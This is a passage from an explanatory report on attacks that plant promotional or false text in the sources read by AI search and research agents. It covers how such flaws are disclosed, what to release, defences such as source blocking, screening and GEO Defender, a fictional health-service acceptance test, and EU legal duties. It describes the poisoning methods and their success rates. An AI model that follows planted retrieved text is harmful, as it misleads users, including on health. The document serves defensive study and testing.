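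If nobody answers, the researcher can contact a computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps coordinate responses to security flaws. The CERT may know of important users, such as hospitals, that should be told first. The hosting site could also add a warning to the model's page. Nobody can update copies that have already been downloaded, and most of the people who have them are unknown, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. The warning would be most useful if it named a safer replacement.

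When many products share a flaw, there are too many people to notify. Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that about 100 planted training examples could change how a language model treated any phrase the attacker chose. Before publishing, they sent the paper to the people behind many popular models and chatbots. They also released their code, although they acknowledged that the attack got past sensible defences. They don't state in their ethics appendix how much notice they gave or how any recipient responded, so readers can't tell whether the notice protected anyone.

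Telling more people also raises the chance of a leak. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 0.33.

The figures are invented, but they show why a researcher might start with the few companies that serve most users and tell the others closer to publication. Every company should get the same publication date, because otherwise the first to announce a fix may reveal the flaw in the others' products.

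Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce the work of notifying many companies. People who receive AI flaw reports don't usually pass them on, so the finder has to fill in a different form for each company. FLARE-AI collects the details once and can send a standard report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Its form has six required fields, and people can also download the report and send it themselves. Organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and CERT helped develop the system. It is still at an early stage, and no company has to act on the reports it receives. The intended recipients don't include forums, so a researcher would probably have to write to them directly.

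### Which parts to release

Authors don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can decide separately about each part of a study.

| Part | Who gains from its release | What is lost by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that an attack works | Users and operators, who can decide how far to trust a system; attackers learn that it is worth trying | People outside the study can't prepare |
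| Aggregate results | Operators who are comparing systems; attackers learn which are weakest | Readers can't judge how serious the problem is |
| The method | Researchers who design safeguards; skilled attackers | Nobody can check the claim, and defenders have to guess what to block |
| Code | Researchers and small operators who want to test their own systems; less skilled attackers | Each defender has to rebuild the attack |
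| Ready-made attack texts | Operators who want a quick test; attackers with no technical skill | Little, if a harmless test set is available |
| A defence or test set | Mainly operators, though attackers can practise against it | Operators get a warning without the means to act on it |

Researchers disagree most about whether to release code. Happe and Cito reviewed 15 prototypes that used language models to break into computer systems, and found that ten had publicly available code. One team withheld its code, arguing that the likely harm outweighed the benefits. Another released its code so that others could check the results and build on them. Happe and Cito favor openness, but their sample includes their own tools, so they are not neutral. They recommend disclosing a flaw in a particular product privately, but openly releasing general testing tools, which defenders have long shared.

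Douglas McKee of Rapid7 makes a similar case in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, arguing that capable attackers write their own code anyway and that defenders can now use AI to turn published code into detection rules within seconds. But he also reports that in December 2025, attackers used newly published code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

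His argument applies less well to planted text. A detection rule for software looks for features of the attack code, but a fluent forum comment may have no such features. Publishing thousands of attack comments might therefore do little to improve a filter while giving spammers ready-made text to post. By contrast, an operator can use code for optimised passages to compare retrievers before choosing one. Withholding any code also delays attackers less than it used to, since AI models can often rebuild a program from a clear description of the method.

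Li and colleagues limited what they released from their 2026 study of dense retrievers. They published their code but didn't redistribute datasets whose licences restrict sharing, so users have to get those from the original source. They would release attack passages only if each one belonged to a specific test setting and was labelled as adversarial, and if the documentation discouraged misuse.

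Labels and documentation won't stop someone who intends harm, but they prevent accidents, such as a developer adding the passages to a real corpus by mistake. Releasing the code adds only a modest risk, because the study used attack methods that were already public. Researchers who develop a new attack would have less reason to follow this approach. They could release a test set about invented products and give the attack code only to operators who request it and can prove their identity. Someone would have to check those requests, and small, little-known operators might find it hard to get access.

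### What conferences require

Conference rules also affect what authors release. USENIX, an association that runs one of the main computer security conferences, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 conference to include an open science appendix, in which authors must say how to get their code and data or explain why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make something public, but it still wants reviewers to see the material if at all possible. For the 2026 conference, USENIX gave exploits for unpatched flaws as an example of what authors could withhold and expected them to share everything else.

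USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix but strongly encourages one. The 2026 conference required an analysis of how the research affected each group of people involved, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Reviewers will still assess ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds or ask for more information.

Authors may report a flaw to companies while reviewers are considering the paper, and they can ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. If the paper is held until then, a company notified on the next submission date, 26 January 2027, would have 197 days before publication.

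Many language-technology conferences use ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service whose checklist requires authors to state whether they discussed potential risks. The guidance mentions adversarial attacks and dual use, and suggests measures such as restricted release and publishing a defence alongside an attack. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, but the service rejects papers whose authors systematically leave out explanations. Since 2025, accepted papers at these conferences have included the completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

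The checklist has no question about whether authors notified anyone. Adding one would take little effort, and the answers would show how many authors contacted companies without mentioning it in their papers, a number Lent and colleagues could not measure.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who reports a flaw also reveals that they tested for it, which can create legal risk. In the United States, the Department of Justice advised prosecutors in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues stress that this is guidance, not law, so some research may still be illegal even if nobody prosecutes it. The guidance doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and other countries have their own rules.

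Testing software on one's own computer is usually safer than testing someone else's service. According to Lent and colleagues, security researchers widely accept local testing even when it breaks a licence agreement, but they expect explicit consent for tests on a third party's servers. This is a professional norm, and a court might disagree with it. Written permission of the kind Carlini and colleagues obtained gives better protection, but it lets the company decide which of its products outsiders may examine.

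One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow its reporting rules. It would protect people who can't negotiate individual permission. But it binds only the company that makes it, so an AI company's promise would not cover text a researcher planted on someone else's forum.

New reporting laws may not help much either. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan as early moves towards mandatory incident reporting. They define an incident as a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. By that definition, a successful attack on a local copy is a flaw but not an incident, so a duty to report incidents would probably not cover it.

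### A model ethics statement

An ethics statement should describe the same attack as the results section. Happe and Cito found a paper that reported full success for its tool in five of ten test networks and partial success in nine, but its ethics section said the tool's limited abilities would limit the harm. The following statement is for an invented attack on RepairDesk, an invented assistant.

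> The attack makes RepairDesk, an open-source home-repair assistant, recommend a spare part that does not exist. An attacker needs only an account on a public repair forum. The authors posted nothing online and tested the attack on a local copy of RepairDesk by adding comments to the search results it received. In 500 runs, the assistant retrieved a planted comment 200 times and recommended the part 80 times. On 2 March 2026 the authors sent private reports to RepairDesk's maintainers, to two companies that sell services built on it, and to the forum, and proposed publication on 31 May. The maintainers released a new version that recommends a part only if two websites mention it. One company installed this version. The other replied that the report was out of scope, so its service may still be vulnerable. The forum will delete planted comments that people report but cannot screen for them.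 With the new version, the original attack succeeded in 10 of 500 runs, and an attack with comments planted on two websites succeeded in 45. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of genuine comments caught only 2% of the planted ones, so the authors do not count it as a safeguard. They are releasing the method, the aggregate results and a test set about invented parts. They are withholding the program that writes the comments and the list of threads that the assistant retrieves most often. Reviewers have seen both, and operators can ask for the program. Withholding it will probably delay a skilled attacker only briefly. Publication may encourage some sellers to try the attack, but the authors decided to publish because many people run RepairDesk on their own computers, and without a public warning they would not know that they need to update. The maintainers have no private way to contact them.

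## Choosing safeguards for a deployed system and testing them

Once an attack is public, anyone who runs a search or question-answering system has to decide whether to add safeguards. The argument for adding them has four premises: outsiders can influence what the system tells people, users can't easily tell when this has happened, the operator can act with less effort than users can, and the protection is worth the resources it takes. An operator who finds that one of these is false for its system has good reason to put fewer resources into safeguards.

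### The case for safeguards

Whether outsiders can influence a system depends mostly on who can write to its corpus. They are unlikely to influence an assistant that searches manuals by three trusted editors, and likely to influence one that reads the open web. In the Cornell Tech experiments on deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who posts throughout a forum instead of on one page. This raised the share of STORM's runs that received planted text from 76.2% to 90.3%, and the share of all its reports that named the invented product or service from 37.1% to 51.4%. OmniThink also received planted text more often (86.4% of runs, up from 57.4%), but the share of its runs in which the report named the invented product or service fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's resistance to the way it filters passages by relevance.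 Two agents that use the same search engine can therefore respond very differently to an attack, so an operator has to test its own system.

Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without the attack, to see whether the attack could be detected from the finished report. The similarity between the two reports' vectors averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Unaltered reports on the same topic were less similar to one another, at 0.72 to 0.80. A check for unusual reports would miss the manipulated ones, which differ from the versions written without the attack by a sentence or two.

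This comparison makes the attack look slightly harder to spot than it is, because the unaltered reports answered different questions on the same topic. Two unaltered reports on the same question would have been a stricter standard. But when a real user asks a question, neither the operator nor the user has an unaltered report to compare with. The test used software instead of readers, so it doesn't show how many people would be fooled.

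Operators can usually check sources with less work than users can. If checking a recommendation takes three minutes, 1,000 people asking about the same topic would need 50 hours in total, and most won't bother. The operator can have a language model check a forum thread once and reuse the verdict until the thread changes. This saves work because agents often retrieve the same pages. In the Cornell study, STORM retrieved user-generated pages 935 times, and 163 pages came up for at least two questions on the same topic.

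Whether a safeguard is worth using depends on the harm it prevents and on what it takes away from people whose questions nobody was attacking. Preventing a false recommendation about an injection, which can put someone in hospital, matters more than preventing a bad restaurant tip, which spoils an evening.

### Who may write to the corpus

An operator with its own corpus can limit who adds documents, record who added each one, and keep incoming emails and uploads in a separate collection. These measures stop outsiders without an account, but not a dishonest employee or a trusted editor who adds a false document in good faith.

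An operator whose system searches the open web can block sites where anyone can post, since it can't control who writes there. The table gives fuller results from the test in which Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from reading eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

| Average per question | All sources | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
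| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity score for the sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking those sites stops every attack that uses them and hardly changes the quality score. Zhang and colleagues still count the missing pages as a real loss, because the agent didn't run more searches to replace them and each report rested on less evidence. They argue that neither score is sensitive enough to measure what forum posts add, such as first-person accounts. A report could lose its only comment from someone who had cancelled the service and still read just as well.

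Researchers could test the loss of community knowledge directly by giving people with a practical problem both versions of a report and asking which one helped. Until someone does, an operator can limit the loss by blocking forums only for questions where a false answer could do serious harm. Other agents may also lose more from blocking. OmniThink reads about six pages per question and would lose nearly a quarter of them.

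A blocklist misses any writable site that isn't on it, along with websites that attackers have built themselves or broken into.

### Source reputation

An operator can give less weight to sources with no track record instead of blocking them. This works against pages on new websites but does little against a comment on a trusted forum. Scoring individual accounts by age and history would help, but the forum has that information and the operator usually doesn't. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which AI search engines removed traditional search spam but remained vulnerable to text aimed at the language model.

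Reputation scores also give operators more power over what people see, which operators may abuse. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, breached the EU's Digital Markets Act by favouring its own services, including flights and shopping, in Google Search rankings. An operator could favour its own services in the same way while claiming to rank results by reliability.

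This is a reason to limit how operators use safeguards, but only a weak reason to go without them. A search operator already controls what people see by ranking results, and without safeguards some of that control passes to whoever posts the most promotional content. An operator can publish its criteria, apply them to its own platforms, tell site owners when it demotes them, and let outsiders check the results. Someone has to enforce these limits, though, and a small operator may face no outside scrutiny.

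### Screening the retrieved text

A language model can also read each retrieved text and judge whether it looks like manipulation. It may catch instructions aimed at the answering model or a comment unrelated to its thread. It will have trouble detecting a believable recommendation of an unfamiliar product. A perplexity filter will too, because fluent text passes it easily.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how many extra model calls screening would take per question.

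| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink | Increase in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening user-generated pages only | 2.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 7–11% |
| Screening every page | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 | 33–61% |

The actual increase in cost is probably smaller, since judging a 25-word extract takes less computation than writing a report. Screening only user-generated pages avoids most of the calls but lets through promotion on company websites. No test has measured how many planted comments either option would catch, so an operator can't yet tell how much protection the extra calls add.

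Another approach, described in *RAGuard* (2026), is to filter retrieved passages by how much each one influences the model's answer. On Natural Questions, the filter stopped all of the team's own attacks, but it needs one run of the language model per passage plus one more, so ten passages take eleven runs instead of one. It may also have trouble with a genuine passage that is the only one with the right answer, because that passage will strongly influence the answer too. The team had not yet tested the filter on PoisonedRAG or other standard attacks.

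Any of these screens will sometimes remove posts by honest people. People may notice and complain when their comment disappears from a forum, but nobody tells them when an AI system has stopped reading their comment. An operator can reduce the harm from a mistaken flag by keeping a doubtful source as a fallback instead of deleting it.

### A defence that sorts sources into three groups

Li and colleagues built this middle option into GEO Defender, which protects AI search against pages rewritten to get more citations. These pages keep their original facts, so fact-checking can't detect the rewriting.

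In the first step of the defence, a re-ranker scores ten candidate pages and passes the best five to the language model. Li and colleagues trained an add-on for an existing small re-ranker, using examples in which both the original page and another genuine page should rank above the rewritten version. In the second step, the language model receives the five pages with a list of written rules describing signs that a page is manipulated or genuine. It uses the rules to decide whether to treat each page as normal evidence, as a fallback for when better sources can't support the answer, or as unusable. A language model produced the rules by comparing cases in which the defence had worked with cases in which it had let an attack through or rejected genuine pages. The whole process used only 36 training examples.

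For the test, the team took 88 other questions, each with ten pages from a web search, and rewrote one of the ten using each of seven published methods, which gave 616 cases. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. The table shows averages for five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the number of genuine citations with the number in answers written without an attack.

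| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Genuine citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| An instruction to watch for manipulation | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The defence also worked against the four rewriting methods left out of training, though less consistently against two of them. With GPT-5.5, the re-ranker alone cut the attack's success rate from 45.5% to 10.1% and kept genuine citations at 98.8%. Adding the rules cut the success rate further, to 5.0%, but lowered genuine citations to 86.7%. An operator that wants a wide range of sources might use only the re-ranker.

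GPT-5.5 also compared the quality of the defended answers with that of answers written without an attack. About a quarter were better and a quarter worse, and the average change was −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-5.5's own answers got slightly worse, by 0.12. Li and colleagues give no figures for delay or price. The defence needs no extra call to the answering model, but the rules make every prompt longer.

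The 50.3% probably overstates what the attacks achieved. Without a defence, the ordinary re-ranker put the rewritten page in the top five in 345 of the 616 cases, or 56%. A page picked at random from ten would be in the top five half the time, so answers might have cited many of these pages without the rewriting. Li and colleagues don't report how often answers cited the original pages.

GEO Defender could harm honest authors. If a hospital hired a consultant to make an accurate page easier for AI systems to cite, the result could look just like an attacker's page. GEO Defender would then cut the share of answers citing it from about half to one in sixteen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers add features that good pages also have, such as statistics and citations. But their measure of genuine citations can't detect this harm, because it counts only pages that nobody had rewritten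 for the test.

The tests of GEO Defender did not include an adaptive attacker. The four unseen methods were not designed to beat it, and its code is now public, so attackers can study it. Until someone tries to break the defence, the 6.2% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about it. The figure also doesn't cover false claims in forum comments, because every page in the test kept its original facts.

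### Independent corroboration

An operator can require a second, independent source before its system recommends something. This helps most against believable claims about things that don't exist, which screening is worst at catching. For example, a forum comment can praise an invented restaurant, but the restaurant will have no food licence and no reviews elsewhere.

According to Li and colleagues, a published method called RobustRAG has the model respond to each passage separately and then combines the responses. If a system takes five passages and follows the majority, an attacker has to plant at least three to decide the answer. The sources also have to be independent. The Chinese promotion network that GEOHUNTER traced usually published a client's articles on several platforms, so a system that only counts pages would count them as several sources that agree. An operator can treat pages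 with matching wording or a shared owner as one source.

Telling the model to prefer claims that other results support may not be enough. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this instruction lowered the attacks' success rate by only about three points. But that was a hard test of the safeguard, because the rewritten pages were accurate and other pages probably agreed with them.

The main drawback of requiring corroboration is that some true and useful information comes from only one person, such as the first patient to notice a side effect. An operator could require corroboration for recommendations but not for warnings. This would preserve some of the value of forums, but it would also let a seller plant false warnings about a competitor.

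### Showing where a claim came from

Citations and labels, like the ones Google puts on some Reddit material, do not remove planted text from the answer. They work best next to the claim, as in "one anonymous Reddit comment recommends".

Citations also have to be correct. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, OmniThink praised the invented restaurant Sol Azteca and cited the websites of two real Austin restaurants. The altered Reddit thread appeared elsewhere in the list of sources. Neither website mentions Sol Azteca, but a reader who only glanced at the citations would be reassured. An operator could catch this mistake automatically by checking that a cited page names the product or business. That check would not catch a claim that correctly cites the planted comment.

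### Monitoring and removal

Some planted text will get past every earlier safeguard, so operators also need to find it afterwards. They can watch for a product name that suddenly appears in many answers, or for new text on a page that many questions depend on. Both signals will produce false alarms when a company launches a real product, and will miss a slow campaign that began before the monitoring did.

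When operators find planted text, they need to block the page, delete any stored copies, and tell the site that hosts it. They can't recall reports that people have already read, but if they keep a record of each report's sources, they can warn the users affected.

Relying on the host site to find the text first is risky. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that nobody discovered for over a decade. Operators can also help by warning one another. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring user-generated pages in common, so a warning about one of them would be useful to the operators of both.

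### An acceptance test for a health service

Suppose a company runs CareQuery, a fictional service that uses medical sites and patient forums to answer 2 million health questions a month. Before testing its safeguards, the team writes down the limits the safeguards must meet, because people who have already seen the results tend to choose limits that their system passes.

The team tests on an emulator, so it never puts planted text online. The team saves the search results for 1,000 questions on 200 topics, adds comments promoting invented supplements to the forum pages, and gives the same results to every version of the service. If each test ran new searches, a thread could drop out of the results between two tests and make the safeguards look better than they are. The attack succeeds if the answer recommends the invented supplement. Outside testers who know every safeguard then get two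 weeks to design a better attack on each version.

Nurses choose 600 genuine forum posts that help answer a question, and the team counts how many the safeguards remove. This count measures what honest users lose and is more sensitive than an overall quality score.

Version 1 gives less weight to unknown sources and screens forum text with a language model. Version 2 also requires a second independent source before it recommends anything to swallow or inject. The percentages in the first three rows are 95% upper bounds, which allow for chance variation in the sample.

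| Measure | Limit | No safeguards | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack: successes in 1,000 runs | Bound under 1% | 100 | 4 (0.9%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| Adapted attack: successes in 1,000 runs | Bound under 2% | Not run | 18 (2.7%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Useful posts removed, out of 600 | Bound under 5% | 0 | 11 (3.0%) | 18 (4.4%) |
| Added cost per answer | Under 20% | 0% | 9% | 15% |

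Version 1 would have passed if the team had tested only the original attack. Version 2 meets every limit, so the team can launch it. The bounds assume independent runs, but questions on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. The team should also calculate the bounds by resampling whole topics, much as Li and colleagues kept all seven rewrites of a question together when they calculated their margins of error.

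Protection that meets the limits may still not be worth its cost. Suppose one question in 1,000, or 2,000 a month, is on a topic that someone is attacking. Without safeguards, 10% of the answers to those questions, or 200, would recommend something false. Version 2 would reduce that to about 18, preventing about 182. If an answer normally costs 2 cents, the extra 15% on all 2 million answers comes to $6,000 a month, or about $33 for each false recommendation prevented.

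The loss of genuine posts affects far more people. If one answer in five uses a helpful forum post, Version 2 removes such a post from 3% of 400,000 answers, or 12,000 a month. That is 66 lost posts for every false recommendation prevented. This may be acceptable for questions about what to inject, but it is hard to justify for questions such as how to sleep with a broken arm. If the team uses Version 2 only for the tenth of questions that ask what to take, the loss falls to about 1,200 posts a month. The service should still block most of the false recommendations, since supplement sellers target those questions.

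The team should repeat the adapted attack every few months and whenever it changes the language model. It should also decide in advance what to do if the service fails this test. For example, it could stop using forum pages to answer treatment questions until a new version passes.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Google Search already has these duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, and Reddit, as a platform. Both have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated services in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

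Article 34 of the law requires these companies to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to public health and consumer protection (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The companies must also analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects the risks (Prighter, *Article 34*). A campaign to promote unproven supplements through AI answers plausibly falls under these rules, but promoting a single invented restaurant probably doesn't, because the risk has to be systemic.

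Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights (Prighter reproduces this text too). Those rights include freedom of expression, so a company has to consider the honest authors whose work its filters remove. The article lists possible measures, and companies choose among them.

The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

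Designated companies must publish the results of their risk assessments, their countermeasures and an independent audit. According to the text of the law published by the Council of the European Union, they may leave out details that would create significant security vulnerabilities, but regulators still get the full version. A company could therefore publish an attack's success rate before and after a safeguard and keep the attack texts private.

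Researchers also have a right to publicly accessible data on these services, and vetted researchers can request more. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. Such access is one of the few outside checks on an operator's power to decide which sources people see.

So far the published assessments have been hard to verify. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews what they cover on elections and public debate, and calls for indicators that would let outsiders check whether countermeasures work. Results like those in CareQuery's table would be one such indicator. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first official EU report on these risks for failing to identify good practices, although the law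 requires it to. CareQuery is far too small for the extra duties to apply, but other laws on health information or consumer protection may apply.
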